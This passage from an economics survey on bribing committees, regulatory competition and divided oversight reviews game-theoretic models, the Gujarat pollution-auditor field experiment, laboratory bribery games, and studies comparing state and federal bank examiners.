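A committee can do better than either pair. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the two kinds of error against each other and ask how much agreement a committee should require. Suppose three members each approve 20% of bad projects and reject 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then approves 10.4% of bad projects and 89.6% of good ones, compared with 20% and 80% for a single member. These figures assume that nobody pays the members for their votes.

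### How a firm can buy a committee for pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) shows that bribing three people can cost almost nothing, though it would seem to cost more than bribing one. In its example, a developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own jointly. She offers so little, and plans to build so densely, that the sale would leave each neighbour worse off, say by $1,000. The neighbours decide by majority vote, so she needs two votes.

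She promises each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus $1,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs:

| How the other two vote | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | −$1,000 + $1,000 + $0.01 = $0.01 |
| Both yes | −$1,000 | −$1,000 + $0.01 |

Voting yes is a cent better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so no vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents in total. The neighbours lose $3,000 between them, and this happens even if the land is worth only $500 to the developer. If one neighbour had decided alone, she would have had to pay him more than $1,000.

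The developer's offer works because no single member controls the outcome. Each can suffer the loss whether or not he agrees to it, and the developer promises full compensation only if a member's vote is decisive, which never happens when the others also accept. Dal Bó proves the result for committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Talking among themselves does not help the members unless they can make binding agreements, because each still gains a cent by breaking his word.

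If approval must be unanimous, the developer has to pay full price again. Each neighbour's vote is decisive when the other two vote yes, so the developer owes all three the full $1,000 and must spend a little over $3,000. Similarly, a firm must pay two regulators in full if both have to approve its project. If either can approve it alone, the firm can promise each of them a large payment for being the only one to say yes. Both then say yes, and the firm owes only the token amount.

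Requiring unanimity makes a ban cheaper for the firm to block. If all three regulators must agree to impose it, the firm can promise each one a cent for voting no, or $1,000 for being the only one to do so. All three then vote no, and the firm blocks the ban for three cents. If any one regulator could impose the ban alone, the firm would have to compensate all three in full.

#### What makes a committee expensive again

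The developer's offer works only if she can see how everyone voted. If she can reward a member only for his own vote, or only for the final result, Dal Bó finds that she must fully compensate two of the three neighbours, which costs about $2,000. Under a secret ballot, she has to do this because she cannot tell which votes were decisive.

Open voting has the advantage that the public can punish individual members for their votes. Suppose members of a public board each lose $200 when people see them vote for a bad project, on top of the $1,000 they lose if it passes. With open votes, the developer must pay all three members $200 each, or $600 in total. With secret votes, the public can only blame the whole board when a bad project passes, so each member loses $1,200 and the developer must compensate two of them, for $2,400. Secrecy protects the board better as long as the personal penalty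 is below $2,000. Above that, bribing the board costs the developer the same under either method, and open voting also lets the public remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

A committee can also protect itself by keeping the right to switch to unanimity after it hears the developer's offer. The developer's cost then depends on how easily the committee can switch. If all three neighbours must agree to switch, she can block it by compensating one of them, for about $1,000. If two votes are enough, she has to spend about $2,000, and if any one neighbour can demand unanimity, about $3,000. That last rule in effect gives every member a veto over everything, and Dal Bó thinks it would make most real committees unworkable.

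Members also have to believe the offer. Dal Bó assumes that the developer keeps her promises, and suggests that a company that deals with one committee after another would want a reputation for doing so. But the promise that matters, the $1,000, never falls due. Members only see her pay cents, so it is hard to know how such a reputation would form. No court would enforce the contract either.

#### Bribes that don't depend on other people's votes

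A buyer can pay less than expected without making such an elaborate promise. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) let the buyer pay each member only for his own vote. They also assume that members do not know how much the others stand to lose, and that members hold out against the buyer whenever holding out is a stable outcome.

Suppose each of the three neighbours would lose between nothing and $1,000, and only that neighbour knows how much. The developer could offer $1,000 each to two of them, for a total of $2,000, which works whatever their losses. Or she could make a smaller offer to all three.

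Suppose neighbours accept the bribe if their loss is below a cutoff v, measured as a share of $1,000, and refuse it if their loss is above v. A neighbour's vote is decisive only if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For a neighbour exactly at the cutoff, the expected cost of voting yes is therefore v × 2v(1 − v). This is greatest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about $296. If the developer offers each neighbour slightly more than that, a neighbour at any cutoff would rather accept, so all three do. She spends about $889, less than half the cost of buying two votes outright.

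In this model the buyer purchases at least about one and a half times as many votes as she needs, unless the committee is too small for that. The extra bribes make each vote less likely to be decisive, so every vote costs less. If the size of the committee and the number of votes required both double, her total cost less than doubles. If the vote must be unanimous, she again gets no discount and must pay each neighbour $1,000.

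The discount depends on members being uncertain about each other's losses. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also consider members who would all lose the same amount and know it. If each would lose $500, the cheapest offer that is certain to work is $500 to each of two members, which saves the firm nothing. A board of strangers may therefore be cheaper to buy than one whose members know each other's interests well.

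A firm may not need bribes to get the policy it wants. *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy* (Dahm, Dur and Glazer, 2012) describes a company that suggests it is more likely to invest in districts whose representatives support that policy. Each legislator who wants the investment votes for the policy because his vote alone may not change the result, even though all of them would be better off if they all voted against it. Because the company hides nothing, rules against hidden payments would not catch this.

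### Work that each regulator leaves to the other

When two agencies can both act on a problem, each can leave it to the other. In a 2003 article on gaps in regulation, the legal scholar William Buzbee called this a regulatory commons, after the common pasture that villagers overgraze because nobody owns it. Agencies neglect shared problems because the one that acts bears the cost and the political risk itself, while others get some of the benefit.

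A simple game shows how adding agencies can reduce inspection. Suppose a dangerous site needs one inspection, which costs an agency $60. If anyone inspects the site, every agency responsible for it avoids a scandal, which is worth $100 to each. A single agency always inspects, because doing so leaves it $40 better off.

When two agencies don't consult each other, each would prefer that the other inspect. An agency that inspects gains $40 for certain. One that waits gains $100 multiplied by the chance that the other inspects. These are equal when that chance is 40%, so if both follow the same strategy in equilibrium, each inspects 40% of the time. Nobody inspects in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). This rises to 46% with three agencies and 57% with ten. Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma.

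The problem disappears if the agencies agree on who will inspect. But Laffont and Martimort's saving depends on regulators deciding without consulting each other, and such regulators are the most likely to leave a job undone. A government could name one agency as the lead, though it would lose some of the overlap. It could also reward an agency for being the only one to inspect. With a reward of $80, each agency in the two-agency case would inspect two times in three, and the chance that neither did would fall from 36% to 11%. Laffont and Meleu's town also uses such a reward, paying $80 for a lone report.

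The reward works only if the government can tell which agency did the work and is willing to pay for vigilance when nothing went wrong. Legislatures more often blame agencies after an accident than reward them for vigilance.

#### Regulators who supervise each other

A government might instead tell each regulator to watch the other. Laffont's warning against this rests on a 1997 paper he wrote with Meleu.

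Suppose a food inspector and a fire inspector review each other's files, and each finds that the other has skipped a visit. Each would lose an $80 bonus if the other reported him. A company bribing either inspector to keep quiet would have to disguise the payment and would lose some of its value in doing so. The inspectors only have to overlook each other's lapses. No money changes hands, so an auditor has nothing to trace, and each can report the other if he breaks the deal. To prevent this deal, the government has to pay each inspector more than $80 to report, which is more than it saves by withholding the other's bonus.

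The two auditors in Kofman and Lawarrée's model also check each other, but neither starts with a lapse of his own to hide, so they cannot trade favours by covering for each other.

One remedy is to make review one-way, so that the fire inspector reviews the food inspector and someone else reviews the fire inspector. This leaves the last person in the line unreviewed. Arranging three agencies in a ring, each reviewing the next, avoids that problem. No two of them can then simply swap favours, and a cover-up requires all three to stay silent. A ring of three is therefore harder to corrupt than a pair, though three agency heads who meet regularly could still agree to collude.

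### Regulators who compete for firms

In the United States, a bank can switch to a more lenient supervisor by changing its charter. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained in 1974 of a "competition in laxity" among bank regulators. An agency that depends on fees loses income when a strict examiner drives a bank away, so a bank's threat to leave gives the agency a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. If other agencies reason in the same way, all of them may end up more lenient than any would be as the only regulator.

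Others see the same competition as a protection for banks. The legal scholar Kenneth Scott gave an early formal account of it in a 1977 article that treated the dual system of state and federal charters as a model of competition in regulation. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, repeatedly defended the dual system in speeches and testimony, arguing that the ability to switch regulators gives a bank some protection against an arbitrary or overbearing one. A regulator without rivals may well be too strict, because it takes the blame when a bank fails but gets little credit for the sound loans that banks make.

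Both sides accept that competition pushes regulators to drop rules that banks dislike, but they disagree about how many of those rules are worth keeping. Suppose a national bank's supervisor limits its property lending. The limit costs the bank $300,000 a year in profit but saves the deposit insurance fund $500,000 a year in expected losses. The supervisor also demands reports that nobody reads, which cost the bank $100,000 a year to prepare. A state supervisor requires neither, so the bank can save $400,000 a year by converting. Society gains $100,000 a year from ending the reports but loses a net $200,000 from ending the limit, so it is $100,000 worse off. If the reports had cost $400,000, the same move would have made society $200,000 better off. The bank would convert in both cases, so its departure doesn't show whether the supervisor was too strict.

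Competition among regulators would do less harm if banks had their own reason to want strict supervision. If depositors stood to lose their money when a bank failed, they might demand higher interest from a bank with a lax supervisor, and a strict charter would be worth paying for. Deposit insurance removes most of that pressure, because insured depositors get their money back whichever agency examined the bank. Large uninsured lenders still have a reason to care, so the argument for letting banks choose their regulator is probably stronger for banks that borrow heavily from them, provided those lenders don't expect a government rescue.

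In *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (1988), the legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey disputed the premise, shared by both sides, that state and federal bank charters really compete. They argued that federal law regulated so much of state banks' business that the choice of charter had lost much of its importance.

This objection weakens both the fear that competition makes regulators lax and the hope that it protects banks. If the federal deposit insurer imposes the lending limit on every insured bank, whatever its charter, a bank that converts saves only the $100,000 it spent on useless reports, and society gains. Competition works well in this case because banks cannot choose the most important rule. But if the federal limit were too strict, a bank could not escape it by changing its charter, and would lack Greenspan's protection where it most needed it.

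Supervisors that share rules can still compete over how their examiners apply them. Two supervisors can enforce the same lending limit and disagree about whether a particular loan is likely to be repaid. Outsiders cannot easily see such judgments, so a supervisor could relax them without anyone but the banks noticing.

The pressure on an agency to be lenient depends partly on who funds it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for routine examinations, so they have less to lose from being strict than the OCC or a state supervisor. They may still care about the number and size of the banks they oversee, which affect their influence in Washington. The theory therefore predicts more leniency from agencies funded by fees, but not how much more.

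The rules for switching regulators matter too. A bank that wants to convert needs the consent of the authority it is joining, which stands to gain from agreeing. Requiring the old supervisor's consent as well would stop banks from escaping unreasonable examiners as well as strict ones. A narrower rule would bar conversion only while a supervisor has a disciplinary case open against the bank. A bank could then no longer convert to end a particular case, but it could still leave because it found its supervisor burdensome in general or because it expected its supervisor to open a case.

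## Experiments with several officials and auditors

An agency funded by fees has a reason to go easy on the firms that pay them, and a private auditor has a stronger one, because a firm can replace its auditor the next year. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced this incentive. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy there that included a second checker. The two-year field experiment is the best controlled evidence on the subject, because it involved real auditors, real factories and a working regulator.

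### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's high-polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to sample its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and made filing false reports grounds for losing their certificate.

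Nobody involved trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about $800. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the samples they reported.

The researchers studied all 473 plants that they judged subject to the audit rule in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual arrangement and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

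- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- From the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned $1,050 an audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

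Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Colleges' readings within the legal limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| New arrangement | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

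The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual arrangement, auditors also kept their false readings plausible by placing them just under the limit. For particles in chimney gases, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where 39% of the auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

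In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the reform did more than attract more honest auditors. It had no clear effect on whether plants filed audits at all. About 30% of plants in each group filed none in a typical year.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution directly. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the drop was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, so if it fell by as much as the average for water, the drop was about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit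 of 30.

Even so, the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest, and many were probably still over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the Board punishes plants. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

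The size of the drop depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual arrangement. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad.

### How much the second checker contributed

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect each would have had alone. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others to work. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could have added a side payment to the auditor's flat fee. An auditor known to be lenient would still have won more business if assignment had not been random.

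There is some evidence on the separate parts of the new arrangement, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution under the arrangement had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The higher fee probably did little by itself, because it gave auditors only about $420 more, while honest sampling raised their costs by an estimated $520.

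The repeat measurements may themselves also have made auditors more accurate. Audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the usual arrangement, where auditors had not expected checks. Recent checks made no such difference at plants under the new arrangement, where auditors already knew they could be checked. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

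The colleges that checked the auditors in Gujarat also had a different relationship with them than paired regulators have with each other in most of the models. The auditors never checked the colleges, so the two could not agree to overlook each other's lapses, and neither could stop the other's report from reaching the Board. The scheme is closest to Kofman and Lawarrée's occasional second audit, with a bonus instead of a heavy penalty.

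Two years may be too short to see such a scheme decay, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. The pollution results also rely on the colleges, which took most of the final measurements. If plants had won over the colleges, both results would look better than they were, though the readings show no sign of this.

The experiment tested a defence against captured auditors and assumed that the regulator acted in good faith. The Board helped to design the reform and already punished serious violations. If it had been ignoring violations as a favour to plants, accurate reports would have given the plants little reason to clean up. Where a regulator does act on what it learns, the reform appears to be worth its cost. The researchers estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but they call the figures far from definitive, and they counted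 only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

### Two officials who must agree

Many organizations require two people in the same office to approve any sensitive decision. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend this rule, known as the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

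In his game, a client can offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever the client sends. The official can reject the offer, or accept it and then decide whether to grant a favour. The favour earns the client 16 units, costs the official 4 and takes 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The client pays before the official acts, so the official can keep the bribe and do nothing.

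In some sessions two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, after which either of them could block the deal. Each group played ten rounds.

| Who decides | Share of possible deals that succeeded | Average bribe offered |
|---|---|---|
| One official with one client | 25% | 3.18 units |
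| One official at a time, with two clients and two officials | 25% | 3.16 units |
| Two officials, each receiving the whole tripled bribe | 47% | 3.58 units |
| Two officials who split the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.15 units |

If each paired official had been as willing to take a bribe as the officials who decided alone, and the two had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Having to split the bribe did little to deter them. Clients offered pairs about 30% more than they offered a single official, and although each official's share was about a third smaller, far more deals went through.

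Schikora attributes the result to the trust that a side deal needs. An official who keeps the bribe and does nothing saves 4 units, but the client may stop paying in later rounds. Pairs of officials, who could talk it over, seem to have seen this better than single officials. In their messages, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others. Pairs were also more willing than single officials to do the favour for a large bribe and, if anything, less willing for a small one.

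Schikora's officials could talk, stayed together for all ten rounds and earned nothing by exposing each other, so the experiment does not test Laffont and Martimort's separated regulators. The models also predict that a second regulator will fail under these conditions. The setup is closer to two colleagues signing the same file, and the result suggests that a veto is weak protection when its holder shares in the bribe.

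The sample was small, with 12 to 24 separate groups for each version of the game. The stakes were also small, at five euro cents a unit. A fixed cost of 4 units replaced the risk of being caught and punished.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the party offering the bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Schikora's participants also met repeatedly, but there the extra person was an official and corruption rose, so the effect may depend on which side the extra person joins.

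### Officials who compete for applicants

Under an any-may-approve rule, theory predicts that officials who can issue the same permit will undercut each other's bribes. *Corruption and competition among bureaucrats* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2020) tested this in a laboratory, where participants played citizens who needed a licence and officials who could demand a bribe on top of the official fee. According to an earlier version, *The Industrial Organization of Corruption* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2016), each citizen at first had to deal with one assigned official, but later could pay to search and get the licence from any office.

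Competition significantly reduced the bribes that officials demanded, both in one-off dealings, such as getting a driving licence, and in repeated ones, such as renewing a building permit every year. Competition worked less well when officials could talk to each other before setting their demands, but they could not sustain their agreements in the long run.

In *Is More Competition Always Better?*, Ryvkin and Serra (2019) varied both the number of offices and the cost of visiting another one. Adding offices had no effect on bribe demands when this cost was high and raised demands when it was low. The working paper behind this article, *Does competition among public officials reduce corruption?* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2013), also reports that a lower visiting cost reduced bribes when the number of offices stayed the same.

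Extra offices can fail to help because it costs money to search among them. Suppose every office demands $40 and it costs $5 to visit another. An applicant whose office demands $44 will pay, because going elsewhere would save $4 and cost $5. Every office can raise its demand in this way, so demands rise towards the most that applicants will pay, whether there are two offices or twenty. The economist Peter Diamond showed this for ordinary shops in 1971.

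Later theorists added customers who compare every seller at no cost. A seller can win these customers only by being the cheapest. This is harder with more rivals, so the seller may give up on them and charge everyone else more. When Ryvkin and Serra presented the same game as an ordinary market, the number of sellers made no difference. They attribute this to how people searched. In the market version, buyers seem to have decided in advance how many sellers to visit, while applicants facing bribe demands decided after each office whether to try another.

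A government can reduce bribes of this kind by making it easier for applicants to go to another office, for example by improving transport or publishing what each office demands. This lesson is harder to apply to capture, because every applicant in these experiments was entitled to a licence and none was trying to escape a rule.

Competition may work better if officials gain something from being honest. In *A market for integrity*, Soraperra, Köbis and colleagues (2023) studied whether competition can reduce bribery in education. They regard their findings as initial evidence for getting the rewards for integrity right, and they think the approach suits governments that cannot reliably monitor and enforce their own rules.

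*The Simple Economics of Extortion* provides field evidence on officials whom a payer cannot choose between. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips in two Indonesian provinces and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. To study these payments, the researchers used changes in the number of checkpoints that seemed unrelated to the bribes. The payments fitted both the theory in which each official controls a permit the payer needs and a theory in which officials exploit drivers who have already come too far to turn back.

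### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments are officials only until the session ends. Schikora's sessions took less than 90 minutes and paid participants about 14 euros on average. A real regulator may go easy on a firm because it might hire her in five years, or avoid exposing a colleague because he will sit on her promotion panel. These games include neither motive, and small payments may be a poor substitute.

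The games' short length also limits what they can show about collusion between regulators. The officials in Ryvkin and Serra's experiment failed to keep up their agreements, but they had only the length of the experiment to learn to trust each other, and two permanent agencies have much longer. On the other hand, real officials who collude can go to prison, which should make them more cautious than people playing for small sums.

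The experiments leave out legal influence. In a bribery game, a client who wants a favour can only pay for it, but a real company can also lobby for a weaker rule, press the legislature to cut the stricter agency's budget, or fund research that both regulators will read. None of the experiments can show whether dividing oversight moves a firm's effort from bribery into these legal channels. Industry in Gujarat used another legal channel when it asked the state's High Court to throw out the audit requirement, arguing that the Board did not follow up on the reports. The court refused, but a win would have ended the audits regardless of who chose the auditors.

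## Statistical studies of bank supervisors

Bank examiners face pressures that the laboratory games leave out. They deal with the same banks and colleagues for years, and some later take jobs in the industry. Each full examination of an American bank ends in a CAMELS rating, which records the examiners' judgment. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used these ratings to compare state and federal examiners who took turns at the same banks, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often.

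### Two examiners for the same bank

Comparing the average ratings that different supervisors give would be misleading, because banks choose their charters. If weak banks chose a lenient supervisor, he might give worse ratings on average than a strict supervisor of sound banks, and so appear to be the stricter of the two.

The Riegle Act of 1994, which was meant to cut red tape, made it easier to compare state and federal bank examiners. Before the act, a state bank could face examinations from both its state and its federal supervisor in the same year. The act cleared the way for the two to alternate, with an examination every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. For example, if the state examines a small bank in January 1998, the FDIC examines it in July 1999 and the state returns in January 2001. Because the turns follow a schedule, the thousands of banks examined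 this way have no reason to be in worse condition when a federal examiner arrives. If federal ratings are still worse on average, the difference must come from the examiners.

The working paper behind the article, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), covers 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. State banks made up about 80% of American commercial banks in those years but held about 38% of the assets. Only banks last rated 1 or 2 were eligible for the rotation, and members of the Federal Reserve System also had to have less than $10 billion in assets. The findings therefore mostly concern small banks that had looked healthy at their previous examination.

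The working paper also shows how much charter choice distorts a simple comparison. Across all American banks and thrifts, the Federal Reserve's ratings were 0.19 points worse than those of state examiners, after adjustments for size, capital and loan quality. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself and allowed for changes over time, the difference fell to 0.10 points.

Among the banks in the rotation, federal examiners made most of the downgrades and fewer than half of the upgrades:

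| Who took turns | Downgrades | Share made by the federal examiner | Upgrades | Share made by the federal examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and state | 655 | 73% | 317 | 35% |
| FDIC and state | 5,291 | 60% | 2,634 | 46% |
| All | 5,946 | 62% | 2,951 | 45% |

"Almost twice as often" slightly overstates the difference for downgrades as a whole. Federal examiners made 1.6 downgrades for every one by a state examiner. The ratio was 2.7 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 for the FDIC. For downgrades to a 3 or worse, the federal-to-state ratio was 2.2.

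On average, the same bank's rating was 0.095 points worse under a federal examiner than under a state one, as if one bank in ten had been rated a full point worse. The difference was largest for the quality of management (0.12 points), where examiners have the most room for judgment, and smallest for liquidity (0.06). State and federal examiners were applying the same rules, so this fits the suspicion that some supervisors apply them more leniently than others.

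### How the banks responded

Banks also reported different figures depending on who had last examined them:

| Measure | Average | Change under a federal examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.09% | +0.07 points |
| Loans at least 90 days late or no longer accruing interest, as a share of all loans | 1.16% | +0.04 points |
| Yearly profit, as a share of assets | 0.96% | −0.02 points |
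| Running costs, as a share of revenue | 67.1% | +0.32 points |
| Growth in lending | 2.96% | no clear change |

The rise in bad loans under federal examiners may reflect earlier reporting rather than more loans going bad. Banks have some freedom over when to admit that a borrower won't repay, and a strict examiner makes them admit it sooner. They then have to set money aside for the loss, which reduces profit. Most of the extra bad loans were in property lending.

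These effects are small. A bank with $100 million in loans would report about $1.16 million of bad loans on average, and about $38,000 more after a federal examination. The effect on capital is also statistically weaker than the effects on bad loans and profit. But each examiner had only about a year before the other took over, which left banks little time to change.

Some banks seem to have prepared for federal examiners, who were stricter than state ones, as their profits, costs and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination. If banks tidied their accounts for federal examiners but not for state ones, the difference between federal and state ratings understates how differently the two would have judged the same accounts.

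### Which examiners were right

A difference between two examiners' judgments doesn't show which of them is wrong. Federal examiners might have been too harsh, in which case state examiners were protecting sound banks from needless trouble.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too lenient. Overly harsh federal exams might have led banks to lend less, but lending grew at about the same rate after federal and state exams. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. It was about 40% wider in a state whose failure rate was one standard deviation above average. It was also wider where banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the 2008 financial crisis, and where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at steeper discounts.

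These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the rotation itself. The gap also widened when local unemployment was high, so a local slump could both cause bank failures and make state examiners more lenient, without either causing the other. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these patterns don't prove causation.

They therefore ran a second test on individual banks. If a bank's federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual, the bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. This held after they allowed for the bank's average past rating and for how much its examiners had disagreed in either direction. The result supports the view that state examiners were missing or excusing trouble. One weakness is that examiners decide which banks get a 4 or a 5, so a federal examiner who had always been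 hard on a bank could help produce the result by giving it one of those ratings. Bank failures would be a better test, but there were too few in the sample.

### Why state examiners were softer

In the January 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. But in the article published in 2014, they found no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, including the "revolving door", in which an examiner goes easy on banks because one of them may hire her later.

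The 2012 version based its case for capture largely on bank size. State supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's assets, so the largest banks matter most to their budgets. The gap between federal and state ratings was about a third wider for banks in the top quarter of their state by size. The 2013 version confirmed that state examiners were softer on larger banks but gave other possible reasons. Large banks employ more local people, and their business is harder for a thinly staffed agency to understand.

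The result on examiners' experience reversed between the 2012 and 2013 versions. In the 2012 version, states with a higher share of experienced examiners were more lenient, which the researchers took as a possible sign of capture, since long-serving examiners are more likely to have job prospects at banks. In the 2013 version, states with a higher share were stricter, which the researchers took as a sign of competence. Both results were only weakly significant, and the two versions measured experience and the gap differently. The reversal makes the result weak evidence for either capture or competence.

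The 2013 version compared three explanations, and the best supported was that state examiners worry about the local economy. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. A shortage of resources also seemed to matter. States that spent more on training had narrower gaps, but that effect was small and disappeared once the researchers added other measures.

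They tested the third explanation, corruption, with the rate at which federal courts convicted a state's officials, a ranking of states' integrity laws and a score for the quality of their institutions. None of these was related to leniency. State and local spending per person was strongly related to it, and some economists treat high spending as a sign of conditions that encourage corruption. The researchers thought it hard to conclude from this that such states were more captured. That is reasonable, but given the spending result, "no support" for corruption sounds a little too firm.

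Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the prospect of jobs in finance made state examiners lenient. They collected the online CVs of former examiners and counted how many had moved to such jobs. States where more examiners had done so were stricter. They suggest that banks hire good examiners, who find more problems. This counts against the idea that job prospects make whole agencies soft. It is weaker evidence about individual examiners, because a state's average could hide a few who went easy on a particular future employer.

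Leniency is also not the same as capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an examiner who spares a bank because she fears for local jobs is captured only if the industry set out to bring that about. The rotation data show what she did, but not whether a bank had pressed her or her superiors to do it. If local banks had persuaded legislators that strict examinations eliminate jobs, the resulting leniency would look the same in the data as leniency from an examiner's honest concern for her state.

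The comparison can also miss capture. It measures the difference between two supervisors' ratings, so if banks had captured both supervisors to the same degree, the difference would be zero. Equal ratings therefore would not prove that both were independent. This matters for the argument over divided oversight, where the greatest worry is that the same influence reaches every overseer.

Differences in ratings can come from information as well as leniency. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts supervisors' ratings from public data with 70 to 80% accuracy, then studied the cases where the actual rating differed. Ratings stayed closer to the prediction when examiners had less access to private information, for example because they were farther from the bank. A state examiner who has known a bank's managers for ten years might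 therefore give it a 2 where a visiting examiner would give it a 3, and she might be right. The link between wide gaps and later distress suggests that better information was not the usual reason for the gap, but it could explain part of it.

When the 2012 version came out, two of its four authors worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors they were comparing. Outsiders can't easily check the work because the ratings are confidential. The 2012 version mentions legal constraints on comparing the federal agencies with one another, which may be why the strongest evidence is about state versus federal examiners and not, say, the FDIC versus the OCC.

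### What the rotation achieved

Rotation between state and federal examiners should limit how long any one examiner can hide a problem. The American evidence on whether it did can be read in two ways. On the hopeful reading, state examiners missed or excused problems, federal examiners found them at the next visit, and banks then booked their losses. On this reading, nobody would have corrected the state ratings without a federal supervisor.

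On the other reading, state examiners stayed lenient for 15 years although they knew that a stricter federal examiner would follow them. They also reversed some of the federal downgrades. A bank's rating was on average 0.07 points worse after its first federal examination, but only 0.02 points worse after the next state examination. The 2012 version had reported that state examiners did not systematically overturn federal decisions, so the later version was more critical of them on this point too.

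The rotation gave state examiners little reason to change. A federal downgrade had no obvious consequences for them, and unlike the schemes of Laffont and Meleu, the law did not reward an examiner who found what her counterpart had missed. A bank rated 3 left the rotation, so a generous 2 also kept a bank on the lighter schedule. The federal agencies could, however, refuse to accept a state's examinations if they thought its department too weak.

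No bank in the sample had only a state supervisor, so Agarwal and colleagues could not measure how much more lenient state examiners would have been without federal ones. Instead, they compared rotation with the earlier arrangement, in which state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. They followed state banks for two years before and after rotation began and matched each one with a similar national bank or thrift, whose supervision had not changed.

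After rotation began, the state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the matched banks, and their reported bad loans fell by 0.15% of all loans. Their costs also fell, which was the purpose of the law. The improvement in ratings is almost as large as the gap between federal and state examiners' ratings, which suggests that banks were treated more leniently when the stricter examiner conducted only every other examination. This interpretation depends on the stricter supervisor's view having prevailed when both were involved. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it must have, because banks would otherwise have kept failing the stricter supervisor's examinations, and they did not.

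They also consider two more favorable interpretations of the alternating system. The state might act as a nurse who does routine checks between the doctor's visits, or state and federal supervisors might play good cop and bad cop to get more out of the banks. But a nurse would not keep overruling the doctor, and it would make little sense for her to be most lenient in a slump, when banks most need a thorough examination. The good cop, bad cop interpretation does not explain the rotation either, because both supervisors were already in place before it began.

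A government that adds a second supervisor to curb leniency seems to get stricter oversight when both supervise at the same time than when they take turns, but at a higher cost. Neither arrangement removed the first supervisor's reasons for being lenient.

### Banks that changed supervisor

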